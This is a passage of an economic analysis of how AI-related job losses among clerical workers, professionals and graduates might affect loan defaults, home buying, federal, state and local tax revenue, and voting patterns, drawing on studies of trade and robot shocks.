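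The size of the shock is also an assumption, and the shock is very large. Unemployment reached 10 percent after the 2008 crisis, while any one of the three invented cases would raise the national rate by about 0.06 percentage points. The loans also represent case B poorly, because many went to landlords who qualified on rental income or to self-employed people who showed bank statements instead of pay slips. The finding that equity protects lenders is more useful. Fewer than 5 percent of the loans, by value, exceeded 80 percent of the home's worth, and about half were below 60 percent.

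The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines a different danger, that AI companies will fail to repay their loans. Outstanding loans to AI-related industries average about 0.8 percent of a large bank's assets. Banks have promised to lend these borrowers much more, equal to about a quarter of the core capital that absorbs a bank's losses. Those loans would go bad if AI disappointed investors, while professionals' mortgages would go bad if AI took the borrowers' jobs. Both could happen in turn, but one happening would not be evidence that the other will.

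### What delinquency data show so far

Americans were behind on 5 percent of their household debt in the third quarter of 2026, up from 4.7 percent in the second, Derby reports. That is close to the normal rate before the pandemic. Donghoon Lee of the New York Fed said that late mortgage payments had "crept up" but that the quality of mortgages remained strong.

Late mortgage payments have risen mostly in low-income areas, which is not where they would have risen most if AI were the main cause. *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the share of mortgage debt becoming seriously delinquent each year rose from about 0.5 percent in 2021 to nearly 3 percent in late 2025 in the lowest-income zip codes, but stayed low in the highest-income ones. The 2021 figure was artificially low because borrowers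 could pause payments during the pandemic.

The same analysis supports the idea that job loss drives missed payments. Over a year, new mortgage delinquency rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points in the counties where unemployment had risen most, and by about 0.2 points where it had been stable or falling. Delinquency was less closely related to falling house prices. But the counties where unemployment rose most were disproportionately in Florida and Minnesota, not around San Jose or Seattle.

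Moise (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Americans With Higher Incomes Are Starting to Fall Behind on Payments* that financial stress was spreading beyond the lowest-income borrowers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York Fed, since the delinquency rate among higher earners can rise and still be low. Higher earners may also fall behind for many reasons besides AI.

The rise in overdue credit card debt overstates how much borrowers' distress has grown. The share of card debt at least 90 days late rose from 7.6 percent in late 2022 to 12.8 percent in early 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026). Much of the rise consists of old debts that lenders have stopped trying to collect but that remain on credit reports. The share of card debt newly becoming seriously delinquent edged down to 6.9 percent in the third quarter,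 still above its pre-pandemic level of 5.2 percent. Lee blames lenders for issuing many new cards during the pandemic to people with lower incomes and credit scores.

Even a real effect of AI would be hard to find in these totals. The Dallas Fed's estimate implies that about 150,000 young people are missing from exposed jobs. If all of them defaulted on an average card balance of $6,678, the total would be about $1 billion, or 0.08 percent of all card debt. That is too small to distinguish from ordinary quarterly movement in the national figures. A study that matched individual borrowers' occupations to their payments could detect the effect, but Anderson and Kogler say that data on mortgage borrowers' occupations are too patchy even for stress tests.

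### Defaults and lost home purchases in cases A, B and C

The invented cases show how one group can default on more loans while the other defaults on more dollars of debt. The inputs are guesses, since no study measures default rates for these groups after AI layoffs. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 clerical workers in case A have mortgages averaging $180,000, and 10 percent of those default. Of the 100,000 professionals in case B, 65,000 have mortgages averaging $400,000, close to the average loan in RiskSpan's test, and 5 percent default. Also suppose that in each group 50,000 people have car loans, averaging $20,000 for the clerks and $30,000 for the professionals, and 80,000 have an average credit card balance. The clerks default on their car loans and cards three times as often as the professionals because they have less saved.

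| | Case A: clerical workers | Case B: professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage defaults | 4,000 | 3,250 |
| Car loan defaults | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Card defaults | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| All defaults | 35,500 | 13,750 |
| Mortgage debt in default | $720 million | $1.3 billion |
| All debt in default | $1.03 billion | $1.43 billion |

Case A produces more than two and a half times as many defaults, but case B puts about 40 percent more money at risk. If professionals' savings ran out and they defaulted on mortgages as often as clerks, the mortgage debt in default in case B would double to $2.6 billion.

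Lenders' final losses depend on house prices. The estimates here assume that lenders recover half of each defaulted car loan and a tenth of each defaulted card balance. RiskSpan's baseline figures imply that they lose about 14 percent of a defaulted mortgage. At that rate, they lose about $320 million in case A and $265 million in case B. The loss is larger in case A because the clerks' card debt is unsecured. In RiskSpan's stress scenario, the loss on a defaulted mortgage is about 30 percent, which raises total losses to about $435 million in case A and $470 million in case B. Professional layoffs therefore cost lenders more than clerical layoffs only if house prices fall a long way, which is most likely where many professionals lose their jobs in the same city.

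The graduates in case C have no mortgages to default on, so they affect housing by not buying homes. Many will also delay renting. Willett expects young people who lose entry-level work to live with their parents for a while. Suppose a graduate needs $35,000 for a 10 percent down payment. Someone earning the expected $60,000 and saving $6,000 a year can save that much in just under six years. A graduate who works as a receptionist for two years, saving $2,000 a year, and then gets the expected job needs a little over seven years. If the graduate's annual saving instead rises slowly from $2,000 to $6,000 over a decade, it takes about nine years.

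If 6,000 of the 100,000 graduates would otherwise have bought a home each year, a delay of one and a third to three and a third years postpones roughly 8,000 to 20,000 purchases, worth $2.8 billion to $7 billion at $350,000 each. The effect on sales could be larger, because people who sell to first-time buyers often use the money to buy their next home. The effect would be smaller if parents helped with down payments.

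Such a delay would barely show up in national lending. The 6,000 buyers would have borrowed about $1.9 billion a year, while lenders issued $595 billion of new mortgages in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fear of job loss may matter more than lost pay at this stage, because it also affects people who still have jobs. Zhu and Arcibal report in the *South China Morning Post* that anxiety about AI and jobs has weighed on housing sentiment in the United States and India, but that there are too few data to measure its effect on home buying in China.

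## How the pay and place of lost jobs change tax revenue

Job losses reduce tax payments sooner than mortgage payments because American employers withhold income and payroll tax from every paycheck. The federal government and states that tax wages therefore start losing revenue the week a job ends. Cities and counties mostly lose revenue later, as shops sell less and houses lose value.

### What the federal government loses with each job

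Federal income tax rates rise with income. In 2026 a single person owes nothing on the first $16,100 of pay, 10 percent on the next $12,400, 12 percent on the next $38,000, 22 percent on the next $55,300 and 24 percent on the next $96,075. The top rate is 37 percent. The payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, is 15.3 percent of pay, starting with the first dollar and split evenly between worker and employer. The Social Security portion, 12.4 points, applies only to the first $184,500 of yearly pay.

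The table applies this schedule to the three invented cases, assuming that each worker is single, has no children or other income, and loses a full year of pay.

| Invented case | Pay per job | Income tax lost | Payroll tax lost | Tax as share of pay | Tax lost on 100,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerical workers | $45,000 | $3,220 | $6,885 | 22% | $1.0 billion |
| B: professionals | $150,000 | $24,734 | $22,950 | 32% | $4.8 billion |
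| C: graduates never hired | $60,000 | $5,020 | $9,180 | 24% | $1.4 billion |

A job in case B pays three and a third times as much as one in case A, but losing it costs the government almost five times as much tax. The income tax alone is nearly eight times as high, partly because the $16,100 exempt from income tax is more than a third of a clerk's pay but only a tenth of a professional's. The share of pay taken in tax rises more slowly above the Social Security cap, because the higher income tax rates barely outweigh the payroll tax that no longer applies. A lawyer earning $300,000 pays about 34 percent.

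The lost revenue also depends on the worker's household. When a clerk whose spouse earns $60,000 loses their job, the government loses $5,400 in income tax, compared with $3,220 for a single clerk, because the spouse's pay already uses up the couple's untaxed allowance and all of the clerk's pay is taxed at 12 percent. A clerk raising two children alone usually pays no federal income tax after child credits, so the government loses only the payroll tax.

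Unemployment benefits add to the cost, and they are larger relative to lost tax for clerks than for professionals. Under the benefit schedule used earlier, a clerk who is out of work for a year collects about $11,300, more than the $10,100 of lost federal tax. A professional collects $15,600, a third of the lost tax. States pay these benefits from a tax on employers.

The government loses more tax per dollar of missing pay from a lasting pay cut than from a year without work, because a pay cut removes the worker's top dollars, which are taxed at the highest rate. If the professional returns to work at $120,000, the government loses $11,750 a year, or 39 percent of the missing pay. If a clerk returns at 15 percent less pay, it loses about $1,840 a year, or 27 percent. It loses $6,000 for each graduate in case C who becomes a receptionist, less than half the figure in the table.

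The job losses seen so far reduce tax revenue very little. If all of the roughly 150,000 young people missing from exposed jobs were earning nothing and would otherwise have earned $60,000, the government would lose about $2.1 billion a year. That is 0.03 percent of the roughly $6.5 trillion in federal revenue that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects for 2030.

### How much profit would replace the lost tax

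When a company replaces a clerk with software, some of the saved pay becomes profit, which the government also taxes. The company saves $48,440, including its half of the payroll tax. If the AI costs 30 percent of the clerk's old pay, as in the clerk example for the layoff trap, profit rises by about $34,900.

| Per job, if AI costs 30% of pay | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax lost | $10,100 | $47,700 | $14,200 |
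| Added profit | $34,900 | $116,500 | $46,600 |
| Corporate tax on it, at 21% | $7,300 | $24,500 | $9,800 |
| Share of lost tax replaced | 73% | 51% | 69% |

At a tax rate of 21 percent, companies would need $4.8 billion of extra taxable profit to replace all the lost tax in case A, $6.8 billion in case C and $22.7 billion in case B. The case B figure is one and a half times the pay the professionals lost, so corporate tax on the saved pay could not replace the lost tax even if the AI were free.

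The true tax rate on profits could be higher than 21 percent, because shareholders may also pay tax on dividends and on gains when they sell, or lower, because companies can deduct the full cost of equipment when they buy it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate an average rate that accounts for both. For new investments earning an ordinary return, they use a rough average of 10 percent, based on CBO's estimate that these will be taxed at around 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings. For older assets and unusually high profits, they use about 28 percent, which combines the corporate rate with 9 percent on shareholders' gains. The 9 percent rate is low because investors can put off selling, and heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the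 income from AI falls into each group, which gives 19 percent, and then subtract 4 points for tax evasion, leaving 15 percent.

At the resulting tax rate of 15 percent, replacing the lost tax would take $6.7 billion of capital income in case A, $31.8 billion in case B and $9.5 billion in case C. The rate is a guess based on other guesses, but even at 28 percent, replacing the lost tax in case B would take more capital income than the professionals earned in pay.

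The calculation leaves out the company that sells the AI, which pays its own staff and may make a profit. It also assumes the employer keeps what it saves. If competition forces the employer to cut prices instead, there is little extra profit to tax.

### RAND's scenarios of displacement

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organization RAND (Price and Suresh, 2026), sets out four scenarios based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI make large profits by charging monopoly prices or sell it at cost. Price and Suresh examine these scenarios for a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor and for a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

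If a few companies own the AI and charge what they like, most of the lost wages become business profit. Price and Suresh calculate that the corporate tax rate would then have to roughly double to match the rate on labor. The arithmetic for the invented cases gives a similar result for professionals. To replace the tax lost in case B from the employers' added profits, the rate would have to rise from 21 to 41 percent, compared with 29 percent in case A.

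If AI is sold at cost, there is less profit to tax and prices fall. National income in dollars and tax revenue could then shrink, even if the country produced as much as before. The federal debt would not shrink, because it is fixed in dollars.

Price and Suresh also conclude that even if displaced workers look for new jobs and find similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. The size of the shock depends on which jobs are lost. Ten percent of American jobs is about 15.5 million. If they all paid what the clerks in case A earn, losing them for a year would cost the federal government about $160 billion in income and payroll tax. If they all paid what the professionals in case B earn, it would cost about $740 billion, or 11 percent of the revenue projected for 2030. No real wave of layoffs would consist entirely of either group, but the range shows that the number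 of lost jobs alone is a poor guide to the lost revenue.

In a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI will probably displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals to be hit hardest. Losses in these well-paid occupations would put the drop in tax revenue nearer the high end of the possible range. The 15-year spread would give people more time to find other work.

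Wenger estimates that about two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. Price and Suresh give a widely quoted figure of 84 percent for 2024, but they count all individual income and payroll taxes as taxes on labor income. That overstates the government's dependence on wages, because the individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains, pensions and the profits of many small businesses.

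### Revenue when the economy grows faster

While RAND's scenarios start from job losses, other economists start from the growth that AI might bring. They find that tax revenue rises, but by less than growth alone would suggest.

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale modeled federal revenue in 2030 under slow and rapid AI growth. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* reports that revenue hardly changes in the slow case. In the rapid case, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year while the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, declines. Revenue is then $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's projection. The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers kept their 2026 share of income, according to the summary quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The falling labor share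 therefore reduces the gain by roughly $200 billion a year. The projected deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, about ten times the gain.

Iselin and Nunn also found that AI could raise revenue by widening inequality among workers, or lower it by narrowing that inequality. This finding and the warning that losing high-paid jobs would damage the budget can both be true, because the effect on revenue depends on who receives the income those workers lose. The table shows the federal income and payroll tax that single people owe on one more dollar under the 2026 schedule.

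| Who receives the extra dollar | Federal tax on it |
|---|---|
| Clerk earning $45,000 | 27 cents |
| Professional earning $150,000 | 39 cents |
| Professional earning $190,000 | 27 cents |
| Professional earning $300,000 | 39 cents |
| Company that keeps it as profit | 21 cents |
| Owners of capital, at Dynan and colleagues' average | 15 cents |

If AI lets a professional on $150,000 take over a clerk's work and pay, inequality widens and the government collects 12 cents more on each dollar of pay that shifts. If AI replaces the professional and the company keeps the pay as profit, inequality may also widen, but the government collects 18 cents less on each dollar. Revenue would also fall if AI helped less skilled workers catch up, because pay would move to people in lower tax brackets.

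Shifting pay to high earners does not always raise tax revenue, because the marginal tax rate dips at $190,000. Someone earning that much has passed the Social Security cap but not yet reached the 32 percent bracket, so pay that moves to them from a clerk brings in no extra tax.

Dynan and colleagues illustrate this over 30 years with four scenarios, which they say are not predictions. Each builds on CBO's projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of national output (GDP) in 2026 to 175 percent. AI raises yearly productivity growth by half a percentage point in the first three scenarios and by a full point in the fourth.

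| Scenario | Who receives the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. More inequality | Top fifth, through pay and capital | None | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | Top fifth, through pay and capital | 2% | 49 points lower |
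| 4. Capital wins | Top fifth, through capital only | 6% | 49 points lower |

Debt falls more in the second scenario than in the first because the extra income goes to people who pay a higher share of it in tax. Federal taxes take an average of 25.9 percent of income from the top fifth of households, compared with 20.6 percent from all households. Income tax revenue rises, but payroll tax revenue falls somewhat because more pay is above the cap on taxable earnings. The government also saves less on health insurance for poorer families because their incomes don't grow.

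In the fourth scenario, AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as in the second, but the debt ends up no lower because the extra income is taxed at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if the same income had gone to the top fifth as a mixture of pay and capital income, debt would have ended 94 points lower, which is below today's level. In this model, who receives the gains affects the budget about as much as whether AI adds half a point or a full point to productivity growth.

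The third scenario reflects much less of the effect of job loss than its name suggests, because Dynan and colleagues assume that other people make up the lost work through longer hours or better skills. National income and total pay are therefore the same as in the second scenario. They note that debt would fall by less if nobody made up the lost work, and they did not estimate the added cost of food aid and similar benefits.

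In the fourth scenario, where capital replaces the missing workers, they leave out the effect of taxing that income as capital instead of pay. They argue that this might change revenue only slightly if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid, because such workers may pay an income tax rate close to or below the rate on capital. This holds in case A for income tax alone, which takes 7 percent of a clerk's pay, but adding payroll tax brings the figure to 22 percent, above the 15 percent rate on capital. For the professionals in case B, the combined figure is 32 percent, so the omission would matter a good deal if they lost their jobs.

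Most of the improvement in these scenarios has little to do with taxes. In the first, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue. Retirees' Social Security benefits, for example, rise with prices, not with workers' pay. Congress could choose to let benefits keep up with pay, and Dynan and colleagues point out that it has generally kept revenue and many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

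Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead. A once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could cut yearly deficits from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, they estimate, but five side effects of AI could take back more than half of that gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives some of their figures for 2036:

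- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age, who would draw pensions and health benefits.
- About 6 million fewer people might be working, which would raise the cost of income support.
- Income would move from pay to capital, lowering the average tax rate.
- Higher interest rates could add $60 billion to the yearly cost of the debt.
- An arms race in AI could add more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade.

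Only the second and third depend on who loses work, and the second counts workers regardless of pay. Losing six million professional jobs would reduce tax revenue by nearly five times as much as losing six million clerical jobs, though the clerks would probably need income support sooner. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates a similarly modest total of at most $1 trillion a year in new net revenue by 2036 in an optimistic scenario.

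### How far the labor share would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, thinks these worries are overdone. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) starts with a labor share of 57 percent and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion. A year of ordinary growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion. The labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent within the year to cancel that rise, and to about 21 percent by the tenth year to keep revenue from ever exceeding its starting level. Over the past 73 years, the labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year.

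ITIF multiplies lost labor income by an average tax rate of 17 percent and subtracts the result from what revenue would otherwise have been. It leaves out tax on the profits that replace this pay, so in this respect it overstates the loss.

Two other choices in ITIF's estimate push the opposite way. The first is the flat tax rate of 17 percent. If the missing income were all professional pay, taxed at 32 percent, a fall just over half as large would cancel a year's growth. The second choice, which matters more, is to measure when revenue would fall below its starting level in dollars, using growth figures that include inflation. Revenue that stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years would shrink by about a third relative to the economy while the cost of pensions, health care and interest kept rising, so a government could be in serious trouble long before its revenue fell in dollars.

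Even so, ITIF is right that it would take an extraordinary change for tax revenue to fall outright. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. By ITIF's method, with only ordinary growth, the labor share would have to fall by about 16 points in four years to bring revenue back to its starting level. In the extreme scenario it falls by 15 points while growth climbs to 15 percent a year, so revenue would almost certainly rise. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by 2030.

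Many displaced workers will move into new occupations, as ITIF expects and as earlier generations did, but evidence on the lasting effects of job loss shows that they often do so at lower pay. When a worker's pay falls, the government loses tax on the difference at the worker's highest rate.

The dispute bears on whether to change the tax system in advance. Price and Suresh recommend relying less on taxes on labor income and more on corporate and excise taxes. ITIF objects that heavier taxes on capital would discourage the investment in AI and research that produces the growth. If both are right, the country would have to decide how much growth to give up to protect its revenue.

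### State budgets

Unlike the federal government, state and local governments mostly can't borrow through a slump, because their rules keep operating budgets close to balance, as Dynan and colleagues note. When revenue drops, they have to use reserves, raise taxes or cut services, often while more residents need help.

California's tax revenue depends unusually heavily on well-paid people. The state's income tax provides about two-thirds of its general fund and rises more steeply with income than the federal one. A single clerk earning $45,000 pays the state roughly $800 a year, while a professional earning $150,000 pays roughly $9,700, or twelve times as much tax on 3.3 times the pay. If every job in case B were in California, the state would lose almost $1 billion a year, compared with about $80 million if every job in case A were there.

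Texas, by contrast, does not tax wages, so it would lose mainly sales tax, in an amount that depends on how much people cut their spending. Suppose half of the lost spending is taxable, at a combined state and local rate of 8 percent. The earlier estimates of $31,000 less spending per clerk and $28,000 less per professional then imply first-year losses of about $1,240 and $1,120. Austin and San Jose both rank high for exposure to AI, but a wave of programmer layoffs would reduce state revenue far more in California than in Texas.

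California's tax revenue also depends on how technology companies pay people. Engineers may receive much of their income as company shares, which the state taxes as wages when they take ownership. Revenue can therefore rise steeply with share prices, even if companies hire nobody. After the dot-com crash, California's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in a single year, mainly because gains on shares and stock options had fallen sharply and to a lesser extent because of layoffs.

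### Cities and counties

Local governments rely mostly on property and sales taxes, plus money from their state. Leo Feler and Mine Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, studied how these revenues changed after the surge in Chinese imports by comparing places whose industries faced more or less of the new competition. In the more exposed places, house prices and business activity fell relative to elsewhere, so local governments collected less and provided less in public services. State and federal governments made up only part of the shortfall. Services suffered more when the rest of the state was also in trouble, because the state then had less to share.

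That last result is a bad sign for clerical job losses, which would be spread widely. A state can help one mill town, but if offices automate in every county at once, the state's revenue drops and it has no unaffected region to draw on. Professional job losses would be more concentrated, which ought to make it easier to help the affected region, but in California that region also pays a large share of the state's income tax.

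The size of the local loss depends on what a place taxes. If a town gets 60 percent of its revenue from property tax and falling house prices cut assessed values by 10 percent, it loses 6 percent of its revenue unless it raises the rate on owners who may be out of work. The effect usually lags, because assessors update values only every year or every few years. California delays it further by limiting the yearly rise in a home's assessed value to 2 percent until the home changes owners. Many long-standing owners there pay tax on far less than the market price, so a slump barely lowers their bills. Local revenue suffers more when people stop selling, because each sale resets the assessed value to the market price.

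Small towns that depend on a government or university collect little property tax from public offices and campuses, which are mostly exempt. Frankfort, Kentucky, where many of the workers exposed to AI are clerks, is one of the Kentucky cities that also tax wages earned there. At a 2 percent rate, each lost job paying $45,000 would immediately start costing such a city $900 a year.

### The present windfall

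For now, AI is bringing some governments more money. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a very large concentration of data centers, lowered residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because of the property tax the data centers pay, according to Fortune (2026). Investors who sell AI shares at a profit also owe capital gains tax.

These receipts come from building AI and from expectations about its profits. Governments would collect them even if AI never displaced anyone, so they don't show that governments will be able to replace the tax on lost wages. They can also disappear regardless of what happens to jobs. According to Bove, the internet boom of the 1990s raised yearly federal revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP, with capital gains taxes the biggest source, but the budget gains were gone within a decade. Loudoun taxes the computers inside data centers as well as the buildings, and computers lose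 value quickly, so its revenue depends on companies continually replacing them.

Taxes on profits may not replace the lost revenue later, either. Brookings describes a hypothetical second stage of AI development in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus in power plants and data centers, leaving little taxable profit. Even in a milder version, taxable income could move away from the places that lost the jobs. The insurer that closes its claims office in Frankfort may rent computing power in Loudoun and send its profits to shareholders in other states, while Frankfort and Kentucky lose the tax on the clerks' pay.

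## How trade and robot job losses changed voting

Towns that lose factories also lose tax revenue, and the people who stay can vote in response. Economists and political scientists have studied how people voted where Chinese imports or industrial robots replaced factory workers, mostly between the late 1980s and 2016. On average, these places moved to the right, but some groups within them moved in opposite directions. Many of the people who changed their votes had probably not lost a job.

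### Affected places and affected people

Like the research on imports and jobs, most of these studies compare more and less exposed areas, but they measure changes in votes. Because counties publish only vote totals, the studies can show how an area's voting changed but not whether the people who lost their jobs changed their votes.

Suppose a furniture plant lays off 300 people in a county with 10,000 voters, and the Republican share then rises one percentage point more than in similar counties. If 100 people switched parties, they could be a third of the laid-off workers, shopkeepers who lost customers, or neighbors who had no losses of their own but disliked seeing the plant shut. The share could also rise without anyone switching, if Democratic voters moved away or Republicans who used to stay home began to vote.

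To measure how job losses affect an individual's vote, researchers need surveys that record both work and votes. Someone who lost an assembly job to robots in 2005 may be driving a delivery van when surveyed, so a study that looks only at current occupations would count that person as unaffected by robots.

### Import competition and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, linked the growth in Chinese imports between 2002 and 2010 to elections for the House of Representatives up to 2016. Because congressional districts cut across local labor markets, the researchers divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one district. The table compares a place more exposed to the import growth than three-quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter.

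| Outcome | Effect of higher import exposure |
|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Fox News's share of cable news viewing, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
| Campaign donations from liberal donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from conservative donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it, 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |
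| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point |

Several of these estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, including the last two. Republicans also won more seats without clearly winning more House votes overall. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the winner, and lost them in districts already safe for one party. The effect on seats was close to zero until 2010, when the import surge was largely over, so it appeared years after the job losses.

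The presidential shift is about one voter in 100. The trade studies found that higher import exposure eliminated factory jobs equal to 1.4 percent of working-age adults by 2019. If only the people who lost those jobs had changed their votes, about 70 percent of them would have had to switch from Democrat to Republican. The two estimates use slightly different gaps in exposure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests most of the shift came from people who had not lost those jobs.

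Yi Che and colleagues instead found that counties more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward the Democrats in both House and presidential elections. Their presidential results cover 1992 to 2008. Autor and colleagues argue that these estimates are hard to compare with their own because the periods and statistical controls differ.

### How the response differed by race

The direction of the shift depended on the affected area's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic white, import competition helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties, it raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning the seat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016 and lowered a moderate Democrat's chance by almost as much. Republicans gained seats overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the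 counties this way raises the risk of a false positive.

Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone For Good*, separated layoffs by the race of the workers who lost their jobs. They counted manufacturing layoffs in each county from 2012 to 2015, whatever the cause, and used national layoff trends in each group to predict local layoffs, so that local events would not distort the result. In the 2016 presidential election, the Democratic share fell where more white workers had lost jobs and rose where more workers of color had. Because these effects partly cancel out, the estimated effect of all manufacturing layoffs together was less than a third as large as the effect of layoffs of white workers, and a simple count of lost jobs would have hidden most of the political response.

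Survey data on up to 63,605 people show the same split among voters. For each additional layoff per 100 workers, the gap in support for Hillary Clinton between white voters and voters of color in the same county widened by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gap between white and Black voters widened by 1.7 to 2.5 points, while Hispanic and Asian voters' response to layoffs did not clearly differ from that of white voters. Layoffs also lowered the turnout of voters of color relative to white voters. Because the method compares people within a county, it measures only the gap between groups, not how far either group moved.

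White workers' layoffs reduced Democratic support less than half as much in 2012 as in 2016. In 2008, when a Republican was president, they had no clear effect. Baccini and Weymouth attribute the 2016 result partly to Donald Trump's promise to revive manufacturing and his appeals to white identity. Three elections are too few to confirm this explanation, but they suggest that the effect of layoffs can depend on who holds office and who is running.

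### Men, women and office workers

There is much less evidence on how responses differ by sex than by race. When Baccini and Weymouth analyzed men and women separately, the racial gap in how people responded to layoffs was larger among men, but the difference could be due to chance. Their data also can't show how voters respond when women lose most of the jobs, because men held 79 percent of manufacturing jobs in 2016. Import competition had opposite effects on marriage depending on whether it hit men's or women's jobs, so the political response might differ too, but that is a guess.

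Layoffs in services had no detectable effect on the 2016 vote in any of the county estimates. Most of the jobs in cases A and B are in services, so this is the American result closest to AI job loss. But service layoffs include many waiters and shop assistants who change jobs often and find new ones quickly. Closing an insurer's claims office might be more like closing a factory than like ordinary turnover in restaurants.

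### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that Trump's support was significantly higher in local labor markets more exposed to robots, after accounting for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

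Autor and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the same three states by assuming half as much growth in Chinese imports. Baccini and Weymouth found that manufacturing layoffs were also decisive. They estimate that the Democrats' national share would have been 3.6 percent higher if layoffs of white workers had been as rare everywhere as in a county at the 25th percentile.

These results can't be added together, because robots and imports caused some of the same layoffs. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so removing almost any influence that added a point to his margin would have changed the outcome. The results therefore reflect how close the election was more than how much robots or imports mattered.

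### Western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured exposure to Chinese imports much as the American studies do. More exposed regions moved to the right and gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. Survey respondents appeared to react to what had happened to their region as well as to their own losses.

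For robots, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated each person's exposure in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They avoided current occupations by predicting what work each person would probably have done before robots spread. In simplified form, the measure is:

V_i = R × Σ_o p_io × a_o

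Here p is the probability that someone of person i's age, sex and education would have worked in occupation o in that region's earlier labor market, a is how easily machines can do that occupation, and R is the pace of robot adoption in the country that year. Suppose assembly work has an automation score of 0.8 and all other jobs score 0.2. An older man without a degree who would have had a 50 percent chance of assembly work has a total of 0.5. A young woman with a degree and a 5 percent chance has a total of 0.23, so the same pace of robot adoption exposes him more than twice as much as her.

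People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. That is a large difference, because these parties averaged about 5 percent support in the sample. In the North region of France in 2002, where exposure varied widely between individuals, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

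The measure describes a person's vulnerability without showing whether they lost a job, but it is more specific to the individual than a regional average. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties at both the regional and individual levels.

### Workers who kept their jobs

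Thomas Kurer used surveys from three rich democracies that followed the same people over many years, which makes it clearer who changes their vote. He tracked people in routine jobs such as bookkeeping and machine operation. Those who kept their jobs while their occupation shrank moved toward right-wing populist parties, while those who became unemployed were more likely to stop voting.

This could explain why a place moves to the right even if the people who lost their jobs do not. A bookkeeper who keeps her job but sees no young colleagues arriving and her pay falling behind would not be counted as displaced. Most experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have so far kept their jobs, so they may be a larger political group than the displaced workers.

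### Why affected places moved to the right

*Lost income* is the simplest explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. If it were the main cause, people whose own finances worsened should have changed their votes most. In a 2016 survey that Baccini and Weymouth analyzed, white people in districts with many layoffs were more pessimistic about the national economy than people of color there, but they didn't report worse personal finances. In Europe, people more exposed to robots did report poorer economic conditions and were less likely to have permanent contracts.

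*Lost status* fits better with Kurer's findings and with the American split by race. In hard-hit districts, white respondents were also more likely than people of color to doubt that the average person could get ahead. Baccini and Weymouth interpret this as a sign that some white voters saw the loss of factories as a threat to their group's position. The survey questions they used don't measure status directly, so other interpretations are possible.

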